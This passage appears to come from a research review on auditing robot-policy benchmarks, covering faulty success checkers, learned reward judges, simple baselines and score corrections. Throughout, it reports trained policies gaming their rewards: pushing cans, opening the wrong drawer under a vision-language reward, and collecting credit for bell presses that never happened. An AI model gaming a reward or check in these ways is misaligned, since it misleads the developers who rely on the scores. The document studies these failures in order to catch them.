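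In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the average success rate on 12 RoboTwin tasks rose from 38.3% to 68.8%. On "move can pot", where the robot has to move a can next to a pot, it rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. In every demonstration of this task, the robot grasps the can, carries it and sets it down, but the trained policy pushed the can into place. It also learned to push in a task where the robot has to place one object beside another. *SimpleVLA-RL* calls this behavior a "pushcut" and presents it as a more efficient solution that the policy discovered for itself.

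As with the knocked bottle, whether this is a fair solution depends on the wording of the instruction. It is fair if the instruction is to move the can next to the pot, but not if it is to pick the can up. The push is at least controlled and repeatable, though it may work less well on a physical can if the simulated one is too light.

Some of the gains were in tasks with known faults. The success rate rose from 42.2% to 60.9% on the task with the bottles and the bin, and from 28.1% to 87.5% on the task with the 1 g hammer. Scoring the trained policy with repaired checkers and realistic masses would show how much of this improvement is real. Some of the overall improvement is certainly real, because the policy also did better on two physical arms without any training on them. Its average success rate there over four tasks, with 50 attempts each, rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. The paper doesn't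 report pushing in any of those four tasks.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Many tasks, especially on physical robots, have no checker, so developers increasingly use reward models that compute a score from camera images and the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what a policy learns from such a score. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They fine-tuned a Diffusion Policy with several rewards and used the simulator's record of the drawers to see what the policy did.

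The reward models included Robometer and RoboReward-8B. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) introduced RoboReward-8B in *RoboReward*. In reinforcement learning on physical robots, its rewards led to better results than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and came closer to matching the results with human rewards.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer, and the share in which it didn't but opened the upper drawer further. The last row shows a repair explained below. Luo and colleagues also ran most of the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts per row.

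| Reward used in training | Middle drawer, simulated | Upper drawer, simulated | Middle drawer, physical | Upper drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's own check | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

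Opening the wrong drawer breaks the instruction, but a developer who watched only the success rate would see it rise by ten points and conclude that the reward worked. In simulation, the robot learned to open a drawer more often after training with Robometer, but it got no better at choosing the right one. The wrong drawer accounted for 45% of drawer openings before training and 48% after. When the simulator's own check was the reward, that share fell to 34%.

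Robometer also looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, that falls to 54%, which is close to guessing. The overall figure hides this weakness because in most failures the robot makes no progress, and Robometer easily distinguishes those from successes.

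Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy, then the best possible policy satisfies:

```
new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(score / β)
```

In the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If, as a simplification, every attempt got the average score for its outcome, then with β = 0.5 successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if it is below the average for successes.

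Success can still fall if optimisation goes far enough and the wrong behaviour has the highest scores. This happened in both runs of a simpler set-up, in which training only selected among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanged policy.

Developers can apply the formula before training because it uses only attempts by the starting policy. They label the attempts as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures, score them all with the reward model, and check whether the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was correct in all nine studies in the paper, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training.

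One of those studies used a different task, stacking a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, the check predicted trouble, and training with Robometer's scores as the reward raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training with the same reward eliminated the wrong stacks.

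The check covers only mistakes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes. It would have predicted the flipped Lego brick only if the untrained arm had sometimes flipped it.

Luo and colleagues repair the reward by copying the simulator's state after each attempt, putting every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and rendering the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moves is simpler, but this rule failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies kept their advantage on the physical arm.

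These experiments can also leak the correct answer to the policy. If the simulator ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, the policy can learn from the ending even if the reward model is useless. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), on vision-language models as rewards, turns off early endings for this reason. Christiano and colleagues took the same precaution in 2017.

### How accurate are learned judges?

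The benchmark FailBench measures how well models judge finished attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 recordings from 14 public sources, 12 of them with physical robots, and kept the labels that each source provided. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, while in many earlier collections someone had staged them or edited a successful recording. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, had the balanced accuracy of 0.77 mentioned earlier. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the successes that the judge recognises (a) and the failures that it recognises (b). These determine what a judge does to a success rate:

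```
reported rate = a × true rate + (1 − b) × (1 − true rate)

reported gap between two policies = (a + b − 1) × true gap
```

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 would shrink the real gap between two policies to 0.54 of its size (2 × 0.77 − 1), so a gap of 20 points would appear as about 11. This assumes that the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both policies. If the rates differ, the judge can also rank the policies in the wrong order.

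The reported rates also depend on which kind of error is more common. Suppose a judge mislabels failures more often than successes, as these models did, and recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures, which also gives 0.77. It would report a 47% success rate for a policy that truly succeeds 20% of the time, and 36% for a policy that always fails.

This last figure is the learned judge's version of a no-op baseline, although a robot that holds still is probably easier to recognise than an average failure. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models do well when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, but badly when it depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. Robometer also gave low scores to most attempts that made little progress. A motionless video is therefore an easy negative control for a learned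 judge, but passing it doesn't show that the judge can detect when a robot uses the wrong drawer.

One FailBench source contains only failures: 30 recordings of a physical arm following scripts written to fail. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of them, Gemma-4-31B, the second-best model, recognised 22, and RoboReward-8B recognised none. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, recognised all 30, but only because it answers "failure" to almost everything. Its balanced accuracy on the other sources was 0.51. A model tested on failures should therefore also be tested on successes, just as a success checker needs both a negative and a positive control.

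Across sources, all five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the models they were built from, and below every general-purpose model except the smallest. More reasoning didn't remove the bias towards "success". A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone.

Cropping the video to the part that shows the outcome helped slightly more, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The models tested include GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

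### A trained judge on a physical robot

A judge can be much more accurate if it only has to judge one scene. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations that test policies on a physical arm around the clock. After each attempt, a classifier uses the final camera image to determine, for example, whether the drawer is open. A second learned policy then resets the scene for the next attempt.

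For each scene, they fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 1,000 labelled images. They tested it on roughly 100 more and on images from runs where a person steered the robot, and used it only if it was more than 95% accurate. If it fell short, they added the images it had got wrong to the training set and tried again. A hundred images is a small test, since 95 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%.

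AutoEval also compares its whole system with people who ran and scored their own trials, using six policies on five tasks. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.94. The largest disagreement was on folding a cloth, where the system counted 12 successes in 50 attempts for one policy and people counted 3 in 50. The two counts came from separate runs, and this is the most extreme of 30 comparisons, so some of the difference may be luck.

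A closer look at 50 attempts at putting a toy aubergine in a sink found three false successes, all linked to a failed reset. The aubergine was presumably still in the sink from an earlier attempt, so the next attempt began with the task already done. This resembles the lbm_eval boxes that started above their goal, except that here the false successes depend on how good the policy is. A policy that never gets the aubergine into the sink never leaves it there for the next attempt, so the error would mostly favour strong policies.

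Testing a motionless robot on its own would therefore miss this fault. To catch it, the test would have to run straight after a successful policy, with only the automatic reset in between. AutoEval has a separate classifier for failed resets, but it evidently missed these. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues suggest that a person review the report afterwards and correct such cases, which takes one or two minutes for 50 attempts.

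AutoEval's accuracy applies to policies that were not trained against its classifier. The classifier works from a single image of a familiar scene, and a policy rewarded when it reports success might learn to produce images that it misclassifies, as the robot hand learned to fool OpenAI's human raters.

### How researchers validate a judge

Wan and colleagues call anything that scores robot behaviour a verifier, and they found three ways of validating one. The most common is to measure how often the verifier agrees with people, or with another reference, on a fixed set of recordings. The result applies only to recordings of that kind. In one study they cite, a judge was eight points less accurate on videos generated by a world model (a network that predicts what a camera would see) than on real recordings of the same tasks.

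A review of 13 datasets and evaluation systems found that, for 11 of them, someone had measured the judge's errors on the kind of data it was meant to score. The two exceptions both use a vision-language model to score generated videos. One, WorldGym, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on real recordings from one source before using it on generated ones. Navasardyan and colleagues measured 0.69 for the same model on FailBench, which draws on many sources.

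Developers can also train a policy with the judge and see how well the policy does. This is closer to what they want to know, but each result requires a training run. Even this can mislead. Luo and colleagues found that the success rate rose while the robot was learning to open the wrong drawer.

The third way is to search for behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts, as SimAudit does for hand-written checkers. Wan and colleagues, whose literature search ended in July 2026, found that nobody in robotics had done this for a learned judge. Every accuracy figure they collected came from attempts that had not been optimised against the judge. *CriticHack*, which appeared in October, partly fills this gap by training policies against two reward models and counting the resulting errors. However, it looks for only one kind of mistake, which Robometer's developers had already reported in RoboReward,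 whereas a search would have to find mistakes that nobody had suspected.

Wan and colleagues propose a cheaper test in the meantime. Developers score the policy before and after training, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of other judges:

```
share of the gain that transfers =
    gain according to the panel / gain according to the training judge
```

A value near 1 means that the panel's scores confirm the improvement, and a value near 0 means that the policy has only learned to score well with its own judge. However, the panel may make the same mistake as that judge. RoboReward-8B gave the starting policy's successes and its wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. A panel of such models would have scored much of what the robot learned from Robometer highly. At least one member of the panel should therefore be a person, or a simulator check that records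 which drawer moved.

A judge's measured accuracy also goes out of date during training, because the policy starts to produce behaviour that was rare or absent when the judge was tested. Christiano and colleagues saw this in a video game experiment where a program compared clips by their true score, but only at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, producing extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. For a model that judges robot attempts, that means labelling a fresh sample of attempts from the latest policy and measuring the judge's errors again.

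## How should the baselines be run, and what should follow from a pass?

Anyone who has a benchmark's simulator can run the simple baselines before training a policy. The steps below combine practices from the audits described above, starting with the step that takes the least effort.

1. Hold the robot still in every fixed scene for the full time limit, once with the gripper open and once with it closed.
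2. Take one successful recording per task and send its commands to the robot in every scene used for scoring.
3. Run a pick-and-place program that knows only the task's number and one stored position per object. Then run the same program with the true positions.
4. List the steps that the instruction requires, before reading the checker's code. For each step, write a script that leaves it out and carries out the rest.
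5. Run the scripted expert in every scene, including scenes that the benchmark skips because the expert fails there. Then run a second version that completes the task in a different but valid way.

In every run, the tester should log the checker's output at each step and let the episode continue after the first success. The log then shows when a pass began and whether it lasted. *CaAP* (2026), which controls a robot through program code, reports results this way for 3,000 runs on LIBERO-PRO. The goal held at some point in 1,617 runs (53.9%) and at the end in 1,487 (49.6%). In 480 runs, a later action undid a goal the robot had already reached. The robot restored it in 350 of those runs, and the other 130 account for the difference between the two rates. Ending each run at its first success would have produced only the 53.9% rate.

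The runs cost little. Kshirsagar and Rypkema paid $3.49 for 200 attempts by a learned policy on rented graphics cards, and the job took 38 minutes with eight running at once. A motionless robot needs no policy and often no camera images, so it should cost less per second of simulation, although nearly all of its episodes will run to the time limit.

### Leaving out one step

An incomplete script should skip one action and then continue, because a script that simply stops may never reach the flaw. RoboTwin's rule for placing a mouse on a stand shows why. These verdicts follow from the rule as described earlier, assuming the mouse starts well away from the stand:

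| Step left out | What the script does | Verdict of the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Closes the gripper beside the mouse, then makes the remaining motions | Failure |
| Carry | Lifts the mouse and puts it back where it was | Failure |
| Lower | Opens the gripper high above the stand | Success, with the mouse still in the gripper |
| Release | Sets the mouse on the stand and keeps the gripper closed | Failure |

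Only the script that skips the lowering finds the defect. If that script stopped above the stand without sending the open command, the rule would correctly return false. The tester also has to judge the scene at the moment of the pass, because the mouse may drop onto the stand a fraction of a second later and look fine in the final picture.

### Partial credit

If a benchmark gives partial credit, the tester should also record the motionless robot's partial score. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, tested five policies in 360 attempts each, and none completed a task. One of its partial scores is the share of slots that hold a correctly placed workpiece at the end. Some workpieces are in place from the start, so the starting scenes already score 12.3%. The policies scored between 11.2% and 12.5%, which is little evidence of skill.

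The benchmark therefore includes a second measure that counts only newly completed transfers. π0.5 scored 0.4% on it and the other four policies scored zero. A policy that ends below 12.3% on the first measure has probably knocked out more workpieces than it put in.

### From results to a diagnosis

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern. Several faults can produce the same pattern, so someone should watch at least one recording before changing any code.

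| Result | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The motionless robot passes at the first step | The scene starts complete | Redraw or remove the scene and recompute every score |
| The motionless robot passes later | Objects settle, fall or roll into an accepted position | Let objects settle before the episode starts, and require success to last |
| One recording passes in most scenes | The scenes vary too little to require sight or feedback | Widen the range of starting positions and repeat the test |
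| The stored positions work as well as the true ones | Objects start close enough to one point | Widen the range, and don't cite the score as evidence of perception |
| The stored positions fail and the true ones work | The scenes require information about where objects are | No repair needed |
| Both sets of positions fail, but the expert passes | The pick-and-place program is poor | Improve the program before drawing a conclusion |
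| An incomplete script passes | Missing condition, proxy signal or loose geometry | Find the line of code, repair it and rescore saved runs |
| The expert fails in some scenes | A fault in the scene, the physics, the checker or the expert | Watch the failures, and publish the share of scenes skipped |
| The expert passes but a valid alternative fails | The checker has an unstated requirement | Add the requirement to the instruction or remove it from the code |
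| Every baseline gets the right verdict, but a policy's score looks odd | A fault that only policies reach | Watch a sample of the policy's passes and failures |

If testers repair only the checker, they can rescore saved recordings, as Chen and colleagues did. They have to run the policies again if they change the instruction, the scene or an object's mass.

### How many scenes are enough?

If a benchmark has a fixed set of scenes and the simulator always gives the same result, running a motionless robot once per scene gives its exact score on that set. A motionless robot would score 2.5% on lbm_eval's 200 scenes, and this figure needs no confidence interval.

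Kshirsagar and Rypkema could rely on this because their software derives each attempt's random seed from the scene's number. Eight machines splitting the scenes therefore produce the same 200 as one machine would. Chen and colleagues found that VLABench, by contrast, doesn't pass the requested seed to the code that generates the scene. Jiang and colleagues add that runs with a learned policy are not exactly repeatable even when everything else matches. The simplest check is to run the motionless robot twice and compare the final positions of the objects.

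When the benchmark draws new scenes at random, a rare flaw can escape. If a share f of scenes passes without any action, then:

```
chance that n runs all miss the flaw = (1 − f)^n
```

| Share of scenes with the flaw | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 119 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

Policies are commonly run 50 times per task, but 50 runs would miss a flaw as frequent as the one in lbm_eval more than a quarter of the time. When no run passes, the same formula gives an upper limit on the true pass rate. At 95% confidence, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, or about 6% for 50 runs.

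These numbers apply to each task separately. Suppose a motionless robot fails all 2,500 runs on a benchmark with 50 tasks. The average free-pass rate is then almost certainly below 0.12%, but each task had only 50 runs, so the robot could still pass 5% of the scenes in any one task.

### Repairing a checker

Song and colleagues repaired each checker's measurements first, then its conditions and finally its timing, because a condition is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. For the mouse and the stand, the changes described earlier amount to:

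```
original:  mouse within 3 cm of the stand horizontally,
           both last gripper commands "open"
           → success at once

repaired:  mouse within 3 cm of the stand horizontally,
           no gripper part exerting force on the mouse
           → success after one full second
```

They removed unstated requirements and added missing conditions, such as requiring an actual shake of the bottle. They kept the tasks and objects the same, and changed a threshold only when it was itself the defect.

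A repair can fail by leaving the defect in place or by making the task harder than the instruction requires. To catch the first problem, Song and colleagues kept the scenes that had revealed the 61 defects as a regression suite for testing each new version. To check for the second, they used the 1,233 expert episodes, which the repaired checkers still accept.

The expert test shows that a checker is too strict only if the checker rejects the expert's own way of doing the task. Suppose an engineer repairs the mouse checker and also requires the mouse to face the way the expert always leaves it. Every expert episode still passes, and the checker rejects all the old false successes. But it now rejects a policy that sets the mouse down sideways, which the instruction allows. RoboTwin's rule about the direction of the shoe has the same fault. A regression suite therefore needs valid episodes that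 differ from the expert's, as well as known false successes.

The one-second rule can create silent failures too. A robot that finishes half a second before the time limit would be scored as a failure, so the limit should be a second longer. An event such as pressing a bell is over too quickly for the rule, so the code could record that the gripper touched the bell and count the press as done from then on.

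People should watch the runs whose verdicts change, especially when a repair to the checker affects one policy more than another. In VLABench's task of taking a drink out of a fridge, Chen and colleagues added a requirement that the robot remove the drink in a controlled way. π0.5's success rate fell from 35% to 31%, while that of one of its faster versions, ProbeFlow, fell from 19% to 9%. The original checker overstated ProbeFlow's success if the robot dropped the carton in all the runs that changed, but the repair introduced a bias if the new rule rejected some careful but jerky removals.

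When the instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, as in RoboTwin's "scan object" task, it is best to publish scores at several tolerances. On that task, the original π0.5 scores lower than ProbeFlow with a sideways tolerance of 25 mm (31% vs. 36%), but higher with 50 mm (58% vs. 50%).

### Correcting a score without repairing the checker

Sometimes nobody can repair the check, for example because it is a learned judge or because only the totals survive. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It reverses the formula given earlier for a learned judge, where a is the share of real successes that the check accepts (its sensitivity) and b is the share of real failures that it rejects (its specificity):

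```
true rate = (reported rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)
```

The earlier correction for free scenes is the special case where a is 1 and b is the share of scenes that are not free.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people, so a is 0.941 and b is 0.969. The corrected infection rate is 2.4%.

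Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. By their variance formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. For a robot policy that rarely succeeds, the equivalent problem would be having too few human-checked failures.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the method often gives negative rates and treats a and b as exactly known. A negative rate can occur by chance or because a and b don't fit the group under study. Researchers who use language models as judges have adopted the same formula, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the main data and the error rates, but it must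 still assume that the judge's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs of review comments it compares.

Robot policies break that assumption badly. Song and colleagues report what share of each policy's passes and failures their repaired checkers reversed, and a and b follow from those shares if the repaired verdicts are right. The last column shows what happens if someone measures a and b on π0.5 and applies them to every policy:

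| Policy on RoboTwin | Original score | a | b | Score after repair | Original score corrected with π0.5's a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 100% | 65% | 90.8% | 95% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 98% | 88% | 65.5% | 67% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 99% | 90% | 61.6% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 98% | 92% | 42.3% | 42% |

The correction raises LingBot-VLA 2.0's score from 93.9% to 95%, when it should fall to 90.8%. Applying LingBot-VLA 2.0's error rates to π0.5 would be worse, giving about 18% instead of 42.3%. The original checkers accepted about a third of LingBot-VLA 2.0's real failures but only 8% of π0.5's, probably because a strong policy's few failures are near misses, which a lenient checker tends to accept, while a weak policy often fails by a wide margin.

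Correcting every score with a single pair of values also can't fix a ranking. The correction applies the same linear function to each score, so the order stays the same whatever the values are, as long as the check is better than chance.

Edwards and colleagues advise estimating a and b separately for each group when the errors differ, which here means for each policy. LingBot-VLA 2.0 really fails about one attempt in eleven, so a person would have to label around 540 attempts to find 50 failures. Those labels would already give a decent estimate of the success rate without the correction, so the correction is worthwhile mainly when there are many more attempts than anyone can label. If the recordings contain the simulator's states, it is better to repair the checker and rescore the attempts.

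### Stating what counts as success

All of these methods assume that people agree on what success is. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success.

They recommend writing detailed criteria before the test. For the ice, these would require that all of it end up in the sink and that the cup be back on the table, upright. The task's designer should write the criteria and someone else should score, because this makes ambiguities easier to spot. When comparing policies, the scorer should alternate between them in one session without knowing which is running.

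Their other main recommendation is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task. One of their policies picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but served it in only 4, so the success rate alone would have made the policy look almost useless.

Researchers have since taken up some of this advice. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) records each stage of eight two-armed tasks, along with collisions, slips and smoothness of motion. On its tray-lifting task, three policies never succeeded but got 35% to 48% of the way through. Such scores are more informative than three zeros, provided a motionless robot scores close to zero.

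The statistics have lagged behind. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that comparisons of manipulation policies often rest on 10 to 60 attempts and that papers often don't report whether the differences are statistically valid. They propose a test that lets the tester look at the results after every pair of attempts and stop early. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, that policy B is better than policy A:

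```
X starts at 1
new X = old X × (1 + k × (score of B − score of A))
```

The scores lie between 0 and 1, and k controls how strongly each result counts. If B is no better than A, X does not grow on average, so a large value is unlikely to arise by chance. Tests of this type usually stop when X reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false claim below 5%. With k fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which B succeeds and A fails would raise X to about 26 (1.5 to the eighth power), which is enough to stop. Snyder and colleagues adjust k as results come in, and report needing up to 70% fewer attempts than a test that fixes the number in advance. The method guards only against luck, so if the checker favours B, the test will reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

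### Existing rules for reporting and gaming

Kshirsagar and Rypkema turned their handling of the free scenes in lbm_eval into reporting rules. They exclude successes in under one second, watch the rest, give a 95% confidence interval with every success rate, and release the result of every episode. They use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that still works when the rate is close to zero. For a policy with no successes in the 195 valid scenes, the interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

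The one-second rule suits this task, where every free pass came almost at once, but in another benchmark an object might take three seconds to roll into place. Watching every success is practical for a policy with 23 successes, but much less so for one with 2,000. Under these rules, nobody watches the failures, so a silent failure would go unnoticed.

They decided not to pool attempts by separately trained copies of a policy. Three copies of their single-step policy, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, scored 2.6%, 5.1% and 11.8%. The intervals for the lowest and highest don't overlap. An interval for one trained copy is therefore weak evidence of what the same method would score if someone trained it again.

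RoboDojo's developers wrote their rules with competing teams in mind. Teams may test privately without releasing anything, but a verified place on the leaderboard has these conditions:

- The policy runs through the official online system.
- Simulated results cover three random seeds, with the mean and standard deviation, and physical results cover all three types of robot.
- The policy passes a further test on hidden layouts.
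- The team releases the trained model, the code, the settings and instructions for reproducing the result.
- Videos of the evaluation are public.

Companies may not fund, sponsor or help run the official evaluation. Three people score each recorded attempt on the physical robots under a double-blind protocol, and the final score is the average of their scores. Teams can appeal a score they think is wrong.

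The hidden layouts defend well against a lookup script or a policy hand-tuned to the public scenes. They don't protect against faulty checkers, such as those Song and colleagues later found in RoboDojo's simulated tasks, if the same code scores both the public and hidden layouts. A rule requiring teams or organisers to run the five baselines would address a different problem from the current rules.

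Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks to publish each policy's result in each scene and to state how large a lead must be to count as an improvement. These per-scene results would also help with auditing, since an average would have hidden the free scenes in lbm_eval.

### What a clean audit can miss

A checker can reject every baseline that ought to fail and still accept a policy's half-finished work. In RoboTwin's bell task, a gripper can pass from up to 2 cm above the bell. The checker correctly fails a motionless robot, whose gripper starts too far away, and an incomplete script that stops 5 cm above the bell. It also correctly passes the expert, which presses the bell. But X-VLA and π0.5 stopped inside the 2 cm gap and got credit for presses that never happened. An incomplete script would have exposed the fault only if its author had happened to make it stop inside that gap too.

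Random motion is an even weaker test. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, ran a policy that draws every action at random, and it scored exactly zero on 89 of 90 tasks. This rules out success by moving at random, but it doesn't show that the tasks require memory, because a random policy rarely even grasps an object. On tasks where the robot must pick the right one of k objects, a policy that can handle objects but remembers nothing would succeed about once in k attempts. With three objects, that is 33%, and the paper uses this higher figure as the floor for such a policy.

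After a clean audit, someone should still watch a sample of the real policies' passes. On RoboTwin, the repaired checkers reversed 10.2% of π0.5's original successes and 3.3% of LingBot-VA's. Watching 50 randomly chosen successes from each policy would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one false pass for π0.5 and about an 81% chance for LingBot-VA.

Spreading the sample over the tasks works better, because the reversed verdicts were concentrated in 4 to 19 of the 50 tasks, depending on the policy. All of π0.5's successes on the bell task were false, so watching one of them would have been enough to reveal the problem. The sample should also include failures. Evo-1 scored zero at putting a stapler on a mat, even though most of its recordings would have shown the stapler where the instruction asked for it.
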